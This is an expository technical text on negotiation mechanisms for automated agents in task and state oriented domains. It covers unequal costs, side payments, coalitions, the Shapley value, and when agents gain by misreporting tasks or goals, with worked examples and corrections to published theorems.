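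Allowing semi-cooperative deals as well as mixed deals can't lower the maximum product of the agents' utilities, but it can leave one agent worse off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's claim that semi-cooperative deals never lead to worse agreements than mixed deals is therefore true of the product but not of each agent's utility. In the encounter with two gray blocks, suppose the goals are worth 4 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. With mixed deals, the agents achieve both goals and each has a utility of 1.5, for a product of 2.25. A fair coin toss to decide whose goal is achieved gives them utilities of 1 and 2.5, for a product of 2.5. If the protocol allows the toss, the mechanism will choose it over the mixed deal, and agent 1 will be worse off. Designers who expect their agents' goals to have low worths may therefore disagree about which kinds of deal the standard should allow.

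## Modelling agents with different costs, and more than two agents

Almost every formula so far relies on symmetric abilities, the assumption that every agent can perform every operation at the same cost. Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that the other details of the cost function don't matter to their SOD model. The assumption simplifies the calculations in four ways:

- One cost function serves everyone.
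- A lottery can swap two agents' roles without changing what either role costs.
- The total cost of a plan doesn't depend on who does which part, so a lottery only shares out a fixed total.
- Costs share a unit, because the same work has the same number attached to it whoever does it.

The fourth point overlaps with the separate assumption that designers can compare their agents' utilities. This section keeps that assumption but no longer assumes that agents have symmetric abilities. So if a job costs agent 1 twice as much as it costs agent 2, agent 1 uses up twice as much of something both owners value equally.

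Real agents could easily differ in this way. One delivery company may have older vans than another, and two identical robots may start at different distances from the same job.

### One cost function for each agent

Let cᵢ(X) be the cost to agent i of the set of tasks X, and let k be the other agent.

| | Same costs | Different costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost in a TOD | c(Tᵢ) | cᵢ(Tᵢ) |
| Expected cost of (D₁, D₂):p | p·c(Dᵢ) + (1 − p)·c(Dₖ) | p·cᵢ(Dᵢ) + (1 − p)·cᵢ(Dₖ) |
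| Expected cost of J:p | p·c(J)ᵢ + (1 − p)·c(J)ₖ | p·cᵢ(Jᵢ) + (1 − p)·cᵢ(Jₖ) |
| Total expected cost of (D₁, D₂):p | c(D₁) + c(D₂) | p[c₁(D₁) + c₂(D₂)] + (1 − p)[c₁(D₂) + c₂(D₁)] |

An agent's utility is still its own stand-alone cost minus its own expected cost. In an SOD, the designer needs to know what each role would cost each agent, so a single cost vector is no longer enough. If an agent can't perform a role, its cost for that role is infinite, and so is its expected cost under any lottery that might assign it the role.

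When agents have different costs, a TOD still always has an acceptable deal, because each agent can do its own tasks. In an SOD, the sum and min conditions no longer apply, because the total cost of a joint plan depends on which agent takes which role. The designer can instead work out which values of p each agent would accept and check whether the two ranges overlap.

For all-or-nothing deals, let a and b be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2, and let C₁ and C₂ be what the whole job would cost each of them. If agent 1 does everything with probability p, the utilities are

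u₁ = a − pC₁ and u₂ = b − (1 − p)C₂.

Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives

p = ½(1 + a/C₁ − b/C₂),

which is the earlier formula when C₁ and C₂ are equal. Substituting this value back into the utilities gives

u₁ = gC₁ and u₂ = gC₂, where g = ½(a/C₁ + b/C₂ − 1).

Each agent therefore saves the same fraction of what the whole job would cost it. The agents have an acceptable all-or-nothing deal only if g is at least 0.

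### Doubling one postman's costs

In the earlier encounter, the two postmen have stand-alone costs of 6 and 4, and one of them could deliver everything for 7. With the same costs per unit of distance, agent 1 does the whole round with probability 9/14 and each agent saves 1.5. Suppose agent 1's costs double, so that its own letters cost it 12 and the whole round costs it 14. Then

p = ½(1 + 12/14 − 4/7) = 9/14,

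exactly as before. Agent 1's expected cost is 9 and agent 2's is 2.5, so they save 3 and 1.5, a total of 4.5.

The odds stay the same because doubling agent 1's costs doubles its utility from every deal, and rescaling one agent's utilities never changes which deal has the largest product of utilities. This is true of all mixed deals, so no other division of the letters would give a larger product.

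The total saving, however, now depends on the odds.

| Probability that agent 1 does everything | Expected costs | Utilities | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 7 | 12, −3 | 9 |
| 3/7 | 6, 4 | 6, 0 | 6 |
| 9/14 | 9, 2.5 | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6/7 | 12, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 |

The agents would together save most if agent 2 always did the round, but agent 2's cost would then be 7 instead of 4. It therefore accepts only deals in which agent 1 does the whole round with probability at least 3/7. The product-maximising mechanism gives the round to agent 1 with probability above 1/2, even though agent 1 has the higher costs.

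### Why payments now matter

When the postmen had equal costs, every all-or-nothing deal saved 3 in total. A payment could not have raised that total, but it could have removed the gamble. For example, agent 2 could have done the round every time for a fee of 4.5, leaving each agent with a certain saving of 1.5.

With unequal costs, the lottery is a wasteful way to compensate agent 2. Raising the probability that agent 1 does the round by 1/14 costs agent 1 one unit but saves agent 2 only half a unit, whereas a payment of one unit from agent 1 gives agent 2 the full unit.

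Suppose agent 2 does everything and agent 1 pays it m. Their utilities are 12 − m and m − 3, so both do at least as well as they would alone if m is between 3 and 12. Splitting the saving equally sets m at 7.5 and gives each agent 4.5. Both do better than under the lottery, and the total saving rises from 4.5 to 9. If the agents would use the lottery instead of working alone when they can't agree on a payment, they would split only the extra 4.5. An equal split then sets m at 6.75, for utilities of 5.25 and 3.75.

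These postmen therefore lose half of the possible saving when payments are banned, whereas they lost nothing on average when their abilities were symmetric. This weakens the case for the ban in any domain where agents differ and their owners already have a way to pay each other.

A designer needs to know why agent 1's numbers are twice as large before recommending a payment. If agent 1 counted in half-miles and agent 2 in miles, agent 1's utilities would also double, but giving agent 2 more of the work would save nothing. The product-maximising lottery is the same whether the agents differ in their costs or only in their units, so the designer can't use it to tell which is true.

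Zlotkin and Rosenschein discuss promises of future work as a substitute for money, but set the idea aside. The agents would have to decide what a promise is worth, when to believe it, how much to discount it for delay, and how much debt to allow. Without a limit on debt, an agent could keep settling old promises by making new ones. They also contrast their approach with market systems such as Michael Wellman's WALRAS, in which agents buy and sell goods in separate auctions and the system calculates equilibrium prices. Such systems assume that agents can transfer utility directly, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model rules out.

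### Agents with different specialities

Doubling all of one agent's costs makes it worse at everything by the same factor. Agents may also be good at different things. Suppose task X costs agent 1 two units and agent 2 six, task Y costs agent 1 six and agent 2 two, and doing both costs either agent the sum, eight units.

If agent 1 has to do Y and agent 2 has to do X, each has a stand-alone cost of 6. Exchanging tasks reduces each agent's cost to 2. If the agents had symmetric abilities, they would gain nothing from a deal, because their tasks don't overlap and doing them together saves nothing.

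The best all-or-nothing deal is a fair coin toss, which gives each agent an expected cost of 4 and saves each only 2, whereas the exchange saves each 4. The earlier proof that an all-or-nothing deal can match any mixed deal in a subadditive TOD therefore fails when costs differ, because it assumes the whole job costs the same whichever agent does it.

A lottery over the exchange would also be pointless. If the agents take their best tasks with probability p and swap otherwise, each saves 4p, so both want p to be 1.

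If each agent starts with the task it does best, each has a stand-alone cost of 2, and the whole job would cost either of them 8. Then g = ½(2/8 + 2/8 − 1) = −¼, so no all-or-nothing deal is acceptable. A designer who drops the assumption of symmetric abilities should therefore compare all the divisions of work, even when each agent's costs are subadditive.

### Lotteries between plans

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that multi-plan deals, in which a lottery chooses between two joint plans, may not require agents to have symmetric abilities. The agents can keep fixed roles within each plan and adjust the probability q of carrying out one plan rather than the other.

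Take the earlier encounter in which the agents want to reverse different stacks, each goal is worth 10, and reversing either stack takes two operations from each agent. Suppose each operation costs agent 1 two units and agent 2 one. Whichever stack they reverse, agent 1 pays 4 and agent 2 pays 2. If agent 1's goal wins with probability q, the utilities are

u₁ = 10q − 4 and u₂ = 10(1 − q) − 2.

These always add up to 4, so the product is largest when both are 2, which requires q = 0.6. Agent 1 gets a better chance of achieving its goal in return for its higher costs, and the agents never have to swap roles.

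The same idea helps when both goals are achievable but swapping roles would defeat them. The couple who share a car can't swap roles in the plan where he drops her off, but they can toss a coin to decide who drives and who takes a taxi, and each still arrives at the right office.

This approach works only if there are two suitable plans, one favouring each agent. Even then, a lottery between the plans can waste effort if one takes much more work than the other.

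### Reallocating resources and tasks with payments

Other models start from individual valuations instead of a common cost function. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006), each agent holds some indivisible resources and has its own utility for every possible bundle. A deal changes the allocation and may involve any number of agents and resources. With payments, the model is equivalent to one Sandholm developed for reallocating tasks, where an agent's utility falls as the cost of its tasks rises.

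Payments must add up to zero, so they only move money between agents. A deal is acceptable if some set of payments leaves every agent involved strictly better off. Endriss and colleagues prove that such payments exist if and only if the deal raises the agents' total utility. If every agent gains after payments, the total must have risen, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if the total rises, each of the n agents can pay

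its own gain − (the total gain)/n,

where a negative figure means that it receives money. This leaves everyone with an equal share of the total gain. When agent 2 takes on all the postmen's work, agent 1 gains 12 and agent 2 loses 3. The formula has agent 1 pay 12 − 4.5 = 7.5, the same as the equal split above.

Any sequence of acceptable deals therefore eventually reaches the highest possible total. The sequence must end, because there are finitely many allocations and each deal raises the total. It can't end below the maximum, because a deal that moved straight to the best allocation would still be acceptable. Without payments, the agents can reach a Pareto optimal allocation, but it may not have the highest total. The postmen's lottery, for example, is Pareto optimal but saves only 4.5 of the possible 9.

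The agents may need complicated deals to get there. In an example from the paper, agent 1 holds two resources.

| Bundle | Utility to agent 1 | Utility to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 2 | 3 |
| r₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 loses four units by giving r₁ to agent 2 and five by giving r₂, while agent 2 gains only three from either resource, so no payment can make either transfer acceptable to both. If agent 1 transfers both resources, it loses seven and agent 2 gains eight, so a payment of 7.5 from agent 2 leaves each better off by 0.5. Agents could not reach this deal under a protocol that allowed them to transfer only one resource at a time.

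Endriss and colleagues show that any deal may be the only way to reach the best allocation, unless it splits into separate deals between different groups of agents. Transferring one item at a time is enough if each item's value to an agent doesn't depend on what else the agent holds. The specialists' tasks meet this condition. Agent 1 could pay agent 2 to take Y, and agent 2 could then pay agent 1 to take X. Without payments, neither transfer would be acceptable alone, so the agents would have to exchange both tasks at once.

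The baseline differs slightly from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's. An agent compares each deal with what it currently holds, which is the same as its stand-alone position only before the first deal. The model does not specify how agents find a good deal or agree on payments.

Not every designer wants the highest total utility. Endriss and colleagues give the example of an Earth observation satellite that several owners pay for, where each owner should get a fair share of its use. They suggest that a designer might then measure success by the utility of the worst-off agent.

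### Agents that control their own actions

*Cooperative Boolean Games* (Dunne, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2008) models agents that can't take over each other's work. Each agent has its own set of actions, which only it can choose to perform. Performing an action has a fixed cost for that agent, and each agent's goal is a logical condition on everyone's actions.

Let M be the total cost of all the actions in the game. An agent's utility is 1 + M minus its own costs if it achieves its goal, and minus its own costs otherwise. This is the worth baseline with a worth of 1 + M for every agent. Since no agent's costs can exceed M, an agent will always bear the costs of achieving its goal if it has to, but prefers to keep them as low as possible.

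In the paper's main example, two agents can each attend a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. Bach costs agent 1 two units and agent 2 one unit, and these costs are reversed for Stravinsky. M is therefore 6. If both agents want to meet, two outcomes are stable, meaning that no agent or group could make all its members better off by changing only their own actions. The utilities of agents 1 and 2 are 5 and 6 if they meet at the Bach concert, and 6 and 5 if they meet at the Stravinsky concert. If one agent wants to meet and the other wants to go out without meeting, no outcome is stable, because one of them always wants to change concert.

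The agents can't even out their costs by swapping roles, since neither can attend a concert for the other. The game doesn't include lotteries, but if the agents tossed a fair coin to choose the concert, each would have an expected utility of 5.5. This would be a lottery between two plans with fixed roles, as in a multi-plan deal.

Stand-alone cost is a less reliable baseline here than in a TOD, because an agent's goal may depend on what other agents do. For example, an agent may be able to bear the cost of action p by itself, but achieve its goal only if another agent refrains from action q.

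Dunne and colleagues also give a bargaining protocol without payments for any number of agents. The agents draw a random order. One proposes a set of actions, and each later agent either rejects the proposal or replaces it with one that is no worse for any agent that has already spoken in that round. If an agent rejects it, the original proposer has to leave and act alone. When goals use only "and" and "or", so that no agent wants another to refrain from something, agents following the paper's equilibrium strategy reach a Pareto optimal agreement in the first round.

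One example from Dunne and colleagues has three agents, each with one action that costs 20. Each agent can achieve its goal by performing its own action, so working separately would cost 60 in total. But any two of the actions satisfy all three goals, which saves 20. In each of the four orders they examine, the agent that goes second does nothing and gets the whole saving. The protocol is therefore fair because the agents' places in the order are drawn by lot.

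### When a third agent joins

In *Coalition, Cryptography, and Stability*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein study how three or more agents share a saving when some of them could make a deal without the others. They begin with three agents in TileWorld, a grid where agents push tiles into holes. Each agent would need 7 steps to fill its own hole. The agents start in different places, so their costs for the same job differ, and one may be able to fill another's hole in far fewer steps.

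Agents 1 and 2 can save 12 steps between them by helping each other, and so can agents 1 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 can save nothing without agent 1. All three together can save 17 steps if agent 1 fills both of the others' holes in 3 steps and one of the others, chosen by lottery, fills agent 1's hole in 1 step. Agent 1 then saves 4 steps, and each of the others expects to save 6.5. But agent 1 would save 6 in a deal with just one of them, so it prefers a two-agent deal, even though that saves the group less.

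Payments would solve this. If agents 2 and 3 each paid agent 1 the equivalent of 1.5 steps, the savings would be 7, 5 and 5, and no pair could do better by leaving. With smaller payments, agent 1 and one partner would still have less than the 12 they could save on their own.

For the general theory, Zlotkin and Rosenschein return to TODs with symmetric abilities and subadditive costs. The saving, or value, of a group S is

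v(S) = the sum of its members' stand-alone costs − the cost of all their tasks together.

The amount a group of agents can save by cooperating doesn't depend on what agents outside the group do, because a Task Oriented Domain has no side effects. Two groups can never lose by merging, so a deal that includes everyone gives the largest total saving. The difficulty is dividing that saving so that no smaller group would rather leave.

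Sometimes no division of the savings can keep every pair in the group. In one encounter, each of three postmen has a stand-alone cost of 4, any two can deliver their letters together for 5, and all three can do so for 8. A pair therefore saves 3, and the full group saves 4. To keep a pair in the group, its two shares must add up to at least 3. The requirements for the three pairs add up to 9 and count every share twice, so the shares must total at least 4.5, but the group saves only 4.

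Suppose the shares are 1, 1 and 2. Agents 1 and 2 can leave and take 1.5 each. Agent 3, now left with nothing, can offer agent 2 a share of 2 and keep 1. Agent 1 can then propose returning to the full group, which has an extra unit to share out. The bargaining can continue this way indefinitely.

### The Shapley value

Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose dividing the saving among the agents according to the Shapley value. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the group's saving when it joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

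In the encounter with no stable division, the first agent to join gets a credit of 0, the second 3 and the third 1, whichever agents they are. Each agent's Shapley value is therefore 4/3. This is better than working alone, but any two agents could still leave and save 1.5 each.

The result is different when costs are concave. Suppose the post office is at one end of a straight street, and agents 1, 2 and 3 have letters for addresses 3, 7 and 8 units away. Their stand-alone costs are 6, 14 and 16, and one round trip of 16 units would deliver all the letters.

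| Group | Separate costs | Combined cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| All three | 36 | 16 | 20 |

An equal split would save each agent about 6.67. Agents 2 and 3 would do better by leaving, since they could then save 7 each. Agent 1 would also have to save more than its stand-alone cost of 6, which is impossible without a payment because an agent's work can't fall below zero.

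The Shapley value gives savings of 4, 8 and 8, so the agents' expected costs are 2, 6 and 8. On a street, this divides the cost of each stretch equally among the agents who need it. All three need the first stretch, which costs 6 there and back, so each agent's share is 2. Agents 2 and 3 split the next 8, and agent 3 bears the last 2 alone. Every pair saves at least as much as it could without the third agent. For example, agents 2 and 3 save 16 between them, compared with 14 if they made a deal on their own.

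The agents can reach these figures by using a lottery to decide who does the whole round. If agents 1, 2 and 3 are chosen with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, their expected costs are 2, 6 and 8. In any subadditive TOD, an agent's probability is the average cost it adds on joining, divided by the cost of the whole job. That average is never negative, so the agents don't need payments, and it never exceeds the agent's stand-alone cost, so no agent expects to do worse than it would alone.

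A result Shapley proved in 1971 implies that this division is always stable when costs are concave. With concave costs, an agent adds less to the cost of a larger group, so it brings a larger saving the later it joins. In the unstable encounter, by contrast, the second agent to join adds 1 to the cost and the third adds 3.

### Drawing lots for the order

Calculating the Shapley value directly requires finding the cost for every possible group of agents, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this by putting the agents in a random order and giving each one the saving it adds when it joins those before it. Every agent's expected saving is still its Shapley value, but 20 agents need only 20 cost calculations.

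If the three postmen draw the order 1, 2, 3, for example, they add 6, 8 and 2 to the cost. They then hold the lottery for the round with probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, which gives them expected savings of 0, 6 and 14. The first agent to join never saves anything, so the agents need to trust the draw.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use encryption to make sure of this. Each agent chooses a random order, encrypts it and sends it to the others. Once all the encrypted messages have arrived, the agents release their keys and combine the orders. The combined order is random as long as one agent chooses at random, even if all the others work together against it. The protocol also needs a penalty for withholding a key, because the last agent to release one could work out the result first and refuse to continue if it didn't like its place.

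### Groups with unequal costs

The link between concave costs and stability depends on the agents having symmetric abilities. Suppose agent 1 has one delivery, which would cost it 10. Agents 2 and 3 have no tasks, but either could make the delivery for 4. Because the encounter has only one task, every agent's costs are modular, the strictest of the three conditions.

If the agents can pay each other, agent 1 and either of the others can together save 6, and adding the third agent saves nothing more. The Shapley value gives 4 of this saving to agent 1 and 1 to each of the others. But agents 1 and 2 then get only 5 between them, so they would do better to leave and share 6, as would agents 1 and 3.

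The only stable division gives agent 1 the whole 6. Agent 1 pays one of the others exactly 4 for the delivery, because either could undercut any higher price. Under the Shapley value, agent 3 would receive 1 even if agent 2 made the delivery, because agent 3 could have made it instead. Designers of groups whose agents have unequal costs may therefore have to choose between rewarding every useful agent and preventing smaller groups from leaving.

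## Checking whether an agent gains by misreporting

So far, each agent has known the other's true tasks, goals and worth. More often, it knows only its own and must rely on what the other declares. Both agents then have a reason to lie, because an agent's share of the work depends on what it declares. Under an equal split in a subadditive TOD, agent 1's expected cost is (c + a − b)/2. If it can understate its stand-alone cost a by 2 units without changing the combined cost c, its expected cost falls by 1 unit.

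Zlotkin and Rosenschein handle private information by adding a preliminary round, the "−1 phase", in which both agents declare their private information simultaneously. The agents then negotiate as if the declarations were true. A mechanism is incentive compatible if neither agent can gain by lying when the other tells the truth. Without this property, designers would put effort into guessing the other side's tasks, and two lying agents might reach a worse deal than two honest ones.

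A designer can test a possible lie in five steps.

1. Calculate the agent's utility when both agents tell the truth.
2. Find the deal that the mechanism would pick if the false declaration were true.
3. Work out what the liar would really have to do under that deal. It must still do anything it hid, and it can skip anything it invented.
4. Subtract that real cost from the liar's true stand-alone cost, and compare the result with step 1.
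5. Check whether the deal could expose the lie.

### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

In a TOD, an agent can misreport its tasks in three ways:

- It can hide a task that it really has.
- It can declare a phantom task, which doesn't exist and which it couldn't produce if asked.
- It can declare a decoy task, which doesn't exist either but which it could create on demand.

A postman can safely hide a letter because he can deliver it privately. If he claims a phantom letter, one that doesn't exist, he is safe only if the deal never requires him to hand it over. He can quickly write a decoy letter to hand over if needed, but a parent who invents an extra child for the school run can't produce the child when the neighbour is due to drive.

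Suppose two postmen each have letters for addresses a and b. Address a is 2 units from the post office, and b is 1 unit away in the other direction. Either postman alone would walk 6 units. Under a pure deal, one walks 4 units to deliver to a and the other walks 2 to deliver to b, for utilities of 2 and 4. This deal ties with the one that swaps their routes, so each postman has an expected utility of 3.

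Agent 1 now claims to have a letter for c, which is 3 units beyond b. Its apparent stand-alone cost rises to 12. Agent 2 would refuse to go to c, because that would cost it 8 instead of 6. Agent 1 therefore gets both c and b, which is on the way. It walks only to b and back, and nobody can tell that it never went to c. Its real cost is 2 and its utility is 4.

This lie fails under all-or-nothing deals. The declared costs are 12 for agent 1, 6 for agent 2 and 12 for all the deliveries together, so agent 1 does everything with probability 3/4. Even if it skips c, its expected cost is 4.5 and its utility falls to 1.5. With probability 1/4, agent 2 has to deliver everything and asks for a letter that doesn't exist.

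A decoy letter avoids that risk. In the eight-place network used earlier, agent 1's letters cost 6 to deliver, agent 2's cost 4, and all of them together cost 7. Agent 1 passes h on its own round, so declaring a decoy letter for h doesn't raise its stand-alone cost. But the combined round doesn't pass h, so the decoy raises the declared combined cost to 9.

| | Truth | Decoy letter for h |
|---|---|---|
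| Declared costs (agent 1, agent 2, combined) | 6, 4, 7 | 6, 4, 9 |
| Probability that agent 1 does everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Agent 1's real expected cost | 4.5 | 4.28 |
| Agent 1's real utility | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Agent 2's real utility | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When agent 1 does the round, it leaves out h and walks only 7. When agent 2 does it, agent 2 really walks 9. Agent 1 gains 0.22 and agent 2 loses 1, so the lie reduces their combined saving by 0.78.

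Agent 1 can use this trick without knowing agent 2's addresses. It does everything with probability ½ + (a − b)/(2c). A decoy on agent 1's own route leaves a unchanged and can only raise c, which moves the probability towards ½. If a is greater than b, agent 1 therefore does the whole job less often, or at worst equally often, so it needs to know only that its own stand-alone cost is the higher one. The same lie would backfire for the agent with the lower cost. A separate paper, *The case of the lying postman*, covers decoys and deception.

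### Hiding a letter on a star

Whether an agent gains by hiding a letter can depend on which of several equally good deals the mechanism picks. Suppose the post office is at the centre of a star and every visit costs 2. Agent 1 has letters for a, c, d, e and f, and agent 2 has letters for a, b, c, d and e. Each has a stand-alone cost of 10, and the combined cost is 12, so each agent gains 4 if both are honest.

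Agent 1 hides its letter for a. Its declared cost falls to 8, but the combined cost stays at 12 because agent 2 still has a letter for a. The apparent saving is 6, or 3 each. In one deal that gives this split, agent 1 visits a and f with probability 3/4 and the other four addresses with probability 1/4. If it is assigned a and f, it delivers the hidden letter when it visits a. Otherwise, it has to make an extra trip. Its real expected cost is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 10 = 5.5, for a utility of 4.5.

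If the mechanism picks the all-or-nothing deal instead, agent 1 does everything with probability 5/12 and otherwise delivers only the hidden letter. Its real expected cost is 5/12 × 12 + 7/12 × 2 = 6.17, so its utility is 3.83, which is less than it would have got by telling the truth.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein average these two results, get about 4.17, and conclude that the lie is beneficial. But 22 ways of dividing the six addresses allow the same equal split, and their definition of a product-maximising mechanism gives tied deals equal probability. Only six of the 22 favour the liar. Across all of them, the chance that agent 1's work includes a is 5/12, the same as in the all-or-nothing deal, so agent 1's average utility is 3.83. The liar gains from this particular lie only if the mechanism tends to choose the deals that favour it, or if it can influence the choice.

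### Why hiding tasks usually fails under all-or-nothing deals

Suppose agent 1 hides some tasks in a subadditive domain. Let x be the resulting fall in its declared stand-alone cost, y the fall in the declared combined cost, and H the cost of doing the hidden tasks alone. Let p* be the probability, after the lie, that agent 1 has to do everything.

The deal now assigns agent 1 less work, and its expected cost for that work is lower by (x + y)/2. But it still has to do the hidden tasks. They add y to its cost if it does the whole job, and H if the other agent does. The lie therefore pays only if

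(x + y)/2 > p*y + (1 − p*)H.

Under subadditivity, adding tasks to a set can't raise its cost by more than those tasks cost alone, so H is at least as large as both x and y.

- If y is at least x, the right side is at least y, which is at least the average of x and y. The lie doesn't pay.
- If x is greater than y, the right side is at least p*y + (1 − p*)x. That is no less than the average of x and y as long as p* is at most ½, which is true whenever agent 1's declared cost is no higher than agent 2's.

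The hidden-letter example in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1989 paper fits this argument. The post office is on a ring of eight places, 1 unit apart. Agent 2 has a letter for the place opposite the post office, while agent 1 has one for a place 3 units away in one direction and one for the place next door in the other. Each agent's own deliveries cost 8, as do all the deliveries combined, so each agent gains 4 by telling the truth. If agent 1 hides the letter for next door, x is 2, y is 0, H is 2 and p* is 3/8. The lie saves it 1 unit of assigned work but adds an expected 5/8 × 2 = 1.25 units to deliver the hidden letter, so its utility falls to 3.75. With pure deals, the same lie would have raised its utility to 6, because agent 1 would refuse to walk the whole ring, agent 2 would have to do it, and agent 1 would only walk next door and back.

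Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that an agent never gains by hiding tasks under all-or-nothing deals in any subadditive domain. Their proof has a gap when the lying agent has the higher stand-alone cost, and a small fax example shows that the theorem is false in that case. Agent 1 has faxes for five offices, agent 2 has faxes for two of the same five, and each connection costs 2. The stand-alone costs are 10 and 4 and the joint cost is 10, so both agents gain 2 by telling the truth. If agent 1 hides a fax for one of the shared offices, its declared cost falls to 8 and it does everything with probability 0.7. Otherwise it only has to send the hidden fax, so its real expected cost is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and its utility is 2.4. Agent 2's utility falls to 1.

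In this example, x is 2 and y is 0. The lie saves agent 1 a unit of assigned work and costs it only 0.6, because it usually has to connect to that office anyway. If the hidden fax had been for an office that only agent 1 needed, x, y and H would all have been 2, and the lie would have made no difference. In a modular domain, an agent can therefore hide a task without risk if it knows that its declared cost will still be the higher of the two. Designers who can monitor calls after the deal could catch the lie when both agents connect to the same office, but the model assumes that nobody discovers a lie that late.

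### What each kind of domain rules out

In a concave domain, an agent never gains by inventing tasks under mixed deals, including all-or-nothing ones. A decoy adds at least as much to agent 1's declared cost as to the combined cost, so neither the apparent saving, a + b − c, nor agent 2's half of it can fall. Agent 2's half is a real saving, since agent 2 would have to carry out any decoy it received. The real total saving can't rise, because the agents still have all the genuine tasks to do, so agent 1 can't get more. The same reasoning applies to phantoms, even without a penalty.

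Zlotkin and Rosenschein make the broader claim that no lie or combination of lies benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals in a concave domain. The fax example is an exception to this too, since modular domains are concave. Their proof shows that hiding tasks lowers the liar's apparent utility. In the fax example, apparent utility does fall, from 2 to 1, but the liar's real utility rises to 2.4.

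Phantoms and decoys also fail under pure deals in a modular domain, because every task has a fixed cost. If agent 1 ends up with its own invented task, its declared costs before and after the deal rise by the same amount, so the task has no effect on its apparent utility. If agent 2 gets the task, agent 1's apparent utility includes a saving it hasn't made.

The table gives the published results, corrected for the exception.

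| Domain | Deals | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | all-or-nothing | can pay if the liar's declared cost is higher (published: never) | a large enough penalty deters it | can pay |
| Subadditive | mixed | can pay | a large enough penalty deters it | can pay |
| Concave | pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
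| Concave | all-or-nothing | can pay if the liar's declared cost is higher (published: never) | never pays | never pays |
| Concave | mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | pure | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | all-or-nothing | can pay if the liar's declared cost is higher (published: never) | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |

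"Can pay" means that an agent gains from the lie in at least one encounter, not necessarily in most. In one example, with pure deals in a modular domain, two postmen both need to visit an address 1 unit from the post office and another 2 units away in a different direction. If both tell the truth, each expects to gain 3. If agent 1 hides its letter for the nearer address, the only deal with a positive product sends agent 1 there and agent 2 to the further address. Agent 1 delivers the hidden letter and gains 4.

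Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjectured in 1989, having considered only hidden and phantom letters, that an agent never gains from a safe lie under mixed deals. They later gave the star example to show that an agent can gain by hiding a task. The average in that example is wrong, but the fax example shows the same thing if tied deals are equally likely. Under mixed deals, six ways of dividing the five offices tie after the lie. Agent 1's utility is only 1.33 in the division that separates the hidden office from the other four, but it averages 2.4 across all six, compared with 2 for telling the truth.

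Misclassifying a domain can also mislead designers about which lies to expect. If database queries were concave, as the TOD paper assumes, no agent would gain by declaring a decoy task under an all-or-nothing deal. But suppose each operation filters by one condition. Agent 1 wants the women who earn over $50,000 and have more than ten years of seniority, which takes three operations. Agent 2 wants all the women who earn over $50,000, which takes two. Three operations produce both lists, so honest agents gain 1 each under such a deal.

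Agent 1 can add a decoy query for everyone who earns over $50,000 and has more than ten years of seniority. It could produce that list as a step towards its real one, so its declared cost stays at 3, but the combined cost rises to 4. The probability that it does everything falls from 2/3 to 5/8, and its real utility rises from 1 to 1.125. Inventing a query takes no effort, so this domain needs more protection than the published classification suggests.

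### False goals in State Oriented Domains

Hiding part of a goal works better in a State Oriented Domain than in a Task Oriented Domain, because the other agent's actions may achieve the hidden part by accident. In a Task Oriented Domain, a postman who hides a letter always has to deliver it himself.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, found that such lies were profitable in some encounters in a blocks domain. The later SOD paper gives an example with three slots. The black block is in slot 1, the white block in slot 2, and a stack of two gray blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the black block on top of a gray block that is on the table in slot 2. Agent 2 wants the white block on top of a gray block that is on the table in slot 1.

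Either agent would need eight operations alone. Together they also need eight in total, because one can hold a coloured block while the other rearranges the rest. One role takes two operations and the other takes six. If a fair coin assigns the roles, each agent expects to perform four operations, four fewer than it would alone, so its utility is 4.

Agent 1 can relax its goal by claiming that it wants the black block on any other block in slot 2. It could achieve that alone at a cost of 2, by putting the black block on the white one. It therefore refuses any deal that costs it more than 2, and the only acceptable deal always gives it the smaller role and leaves the other six operations to Agent 2. Once the white block is on a gray one in slot 1, only the other gray block is left to go under the black one in slot 2. Agent 1 therefore achieves its real goal, with a real utility of 8 − 2 =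 6.

| Agent 1's declared goal | Declared cost | Agent 1's cost in the deal | Agent 1's real utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8 | 4 (expected) | 4 | 4 |
| Black block on any block in slot 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Slot 3 empty and nothing on the black block | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The goal in the last row doesn't mention slot 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that declaring this goal forces the agents into the same deal, but a plan that puts the black block on top of the white one in slot 1 would satisfy both declared goals at the same cost. Agent 1 would then miss its real goal, so it also has to steer the negotiation towards the right plan. A lie like this succeeds only if the final state satisfies agent 1's real goal as well as the declared ones.

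Agents can also gain by lying when their goals contradict each other. In the earlier semi-cooperative example, they share the work of reversing a stack and then toss a coin over where another block goes. If each goal is worth its stand-alone cost of 10, honest agents gain 2 each. Agent 1 can claim that it doesn't mind which slot the reversed stack is in, which cuts its declared cost to 6. It then appears to gain less from winning, so the mechanism gives it a higher probability of winning. The probability that maximises the product of the agents' utilities is 5/8, which gives Agent 1 a real utility of 5/8 × 8 − 2 = 3. The SOD paper gives about 2.57, because it uses a declared cost of 8 and equalises the agents' utilities instead of maximising their product.

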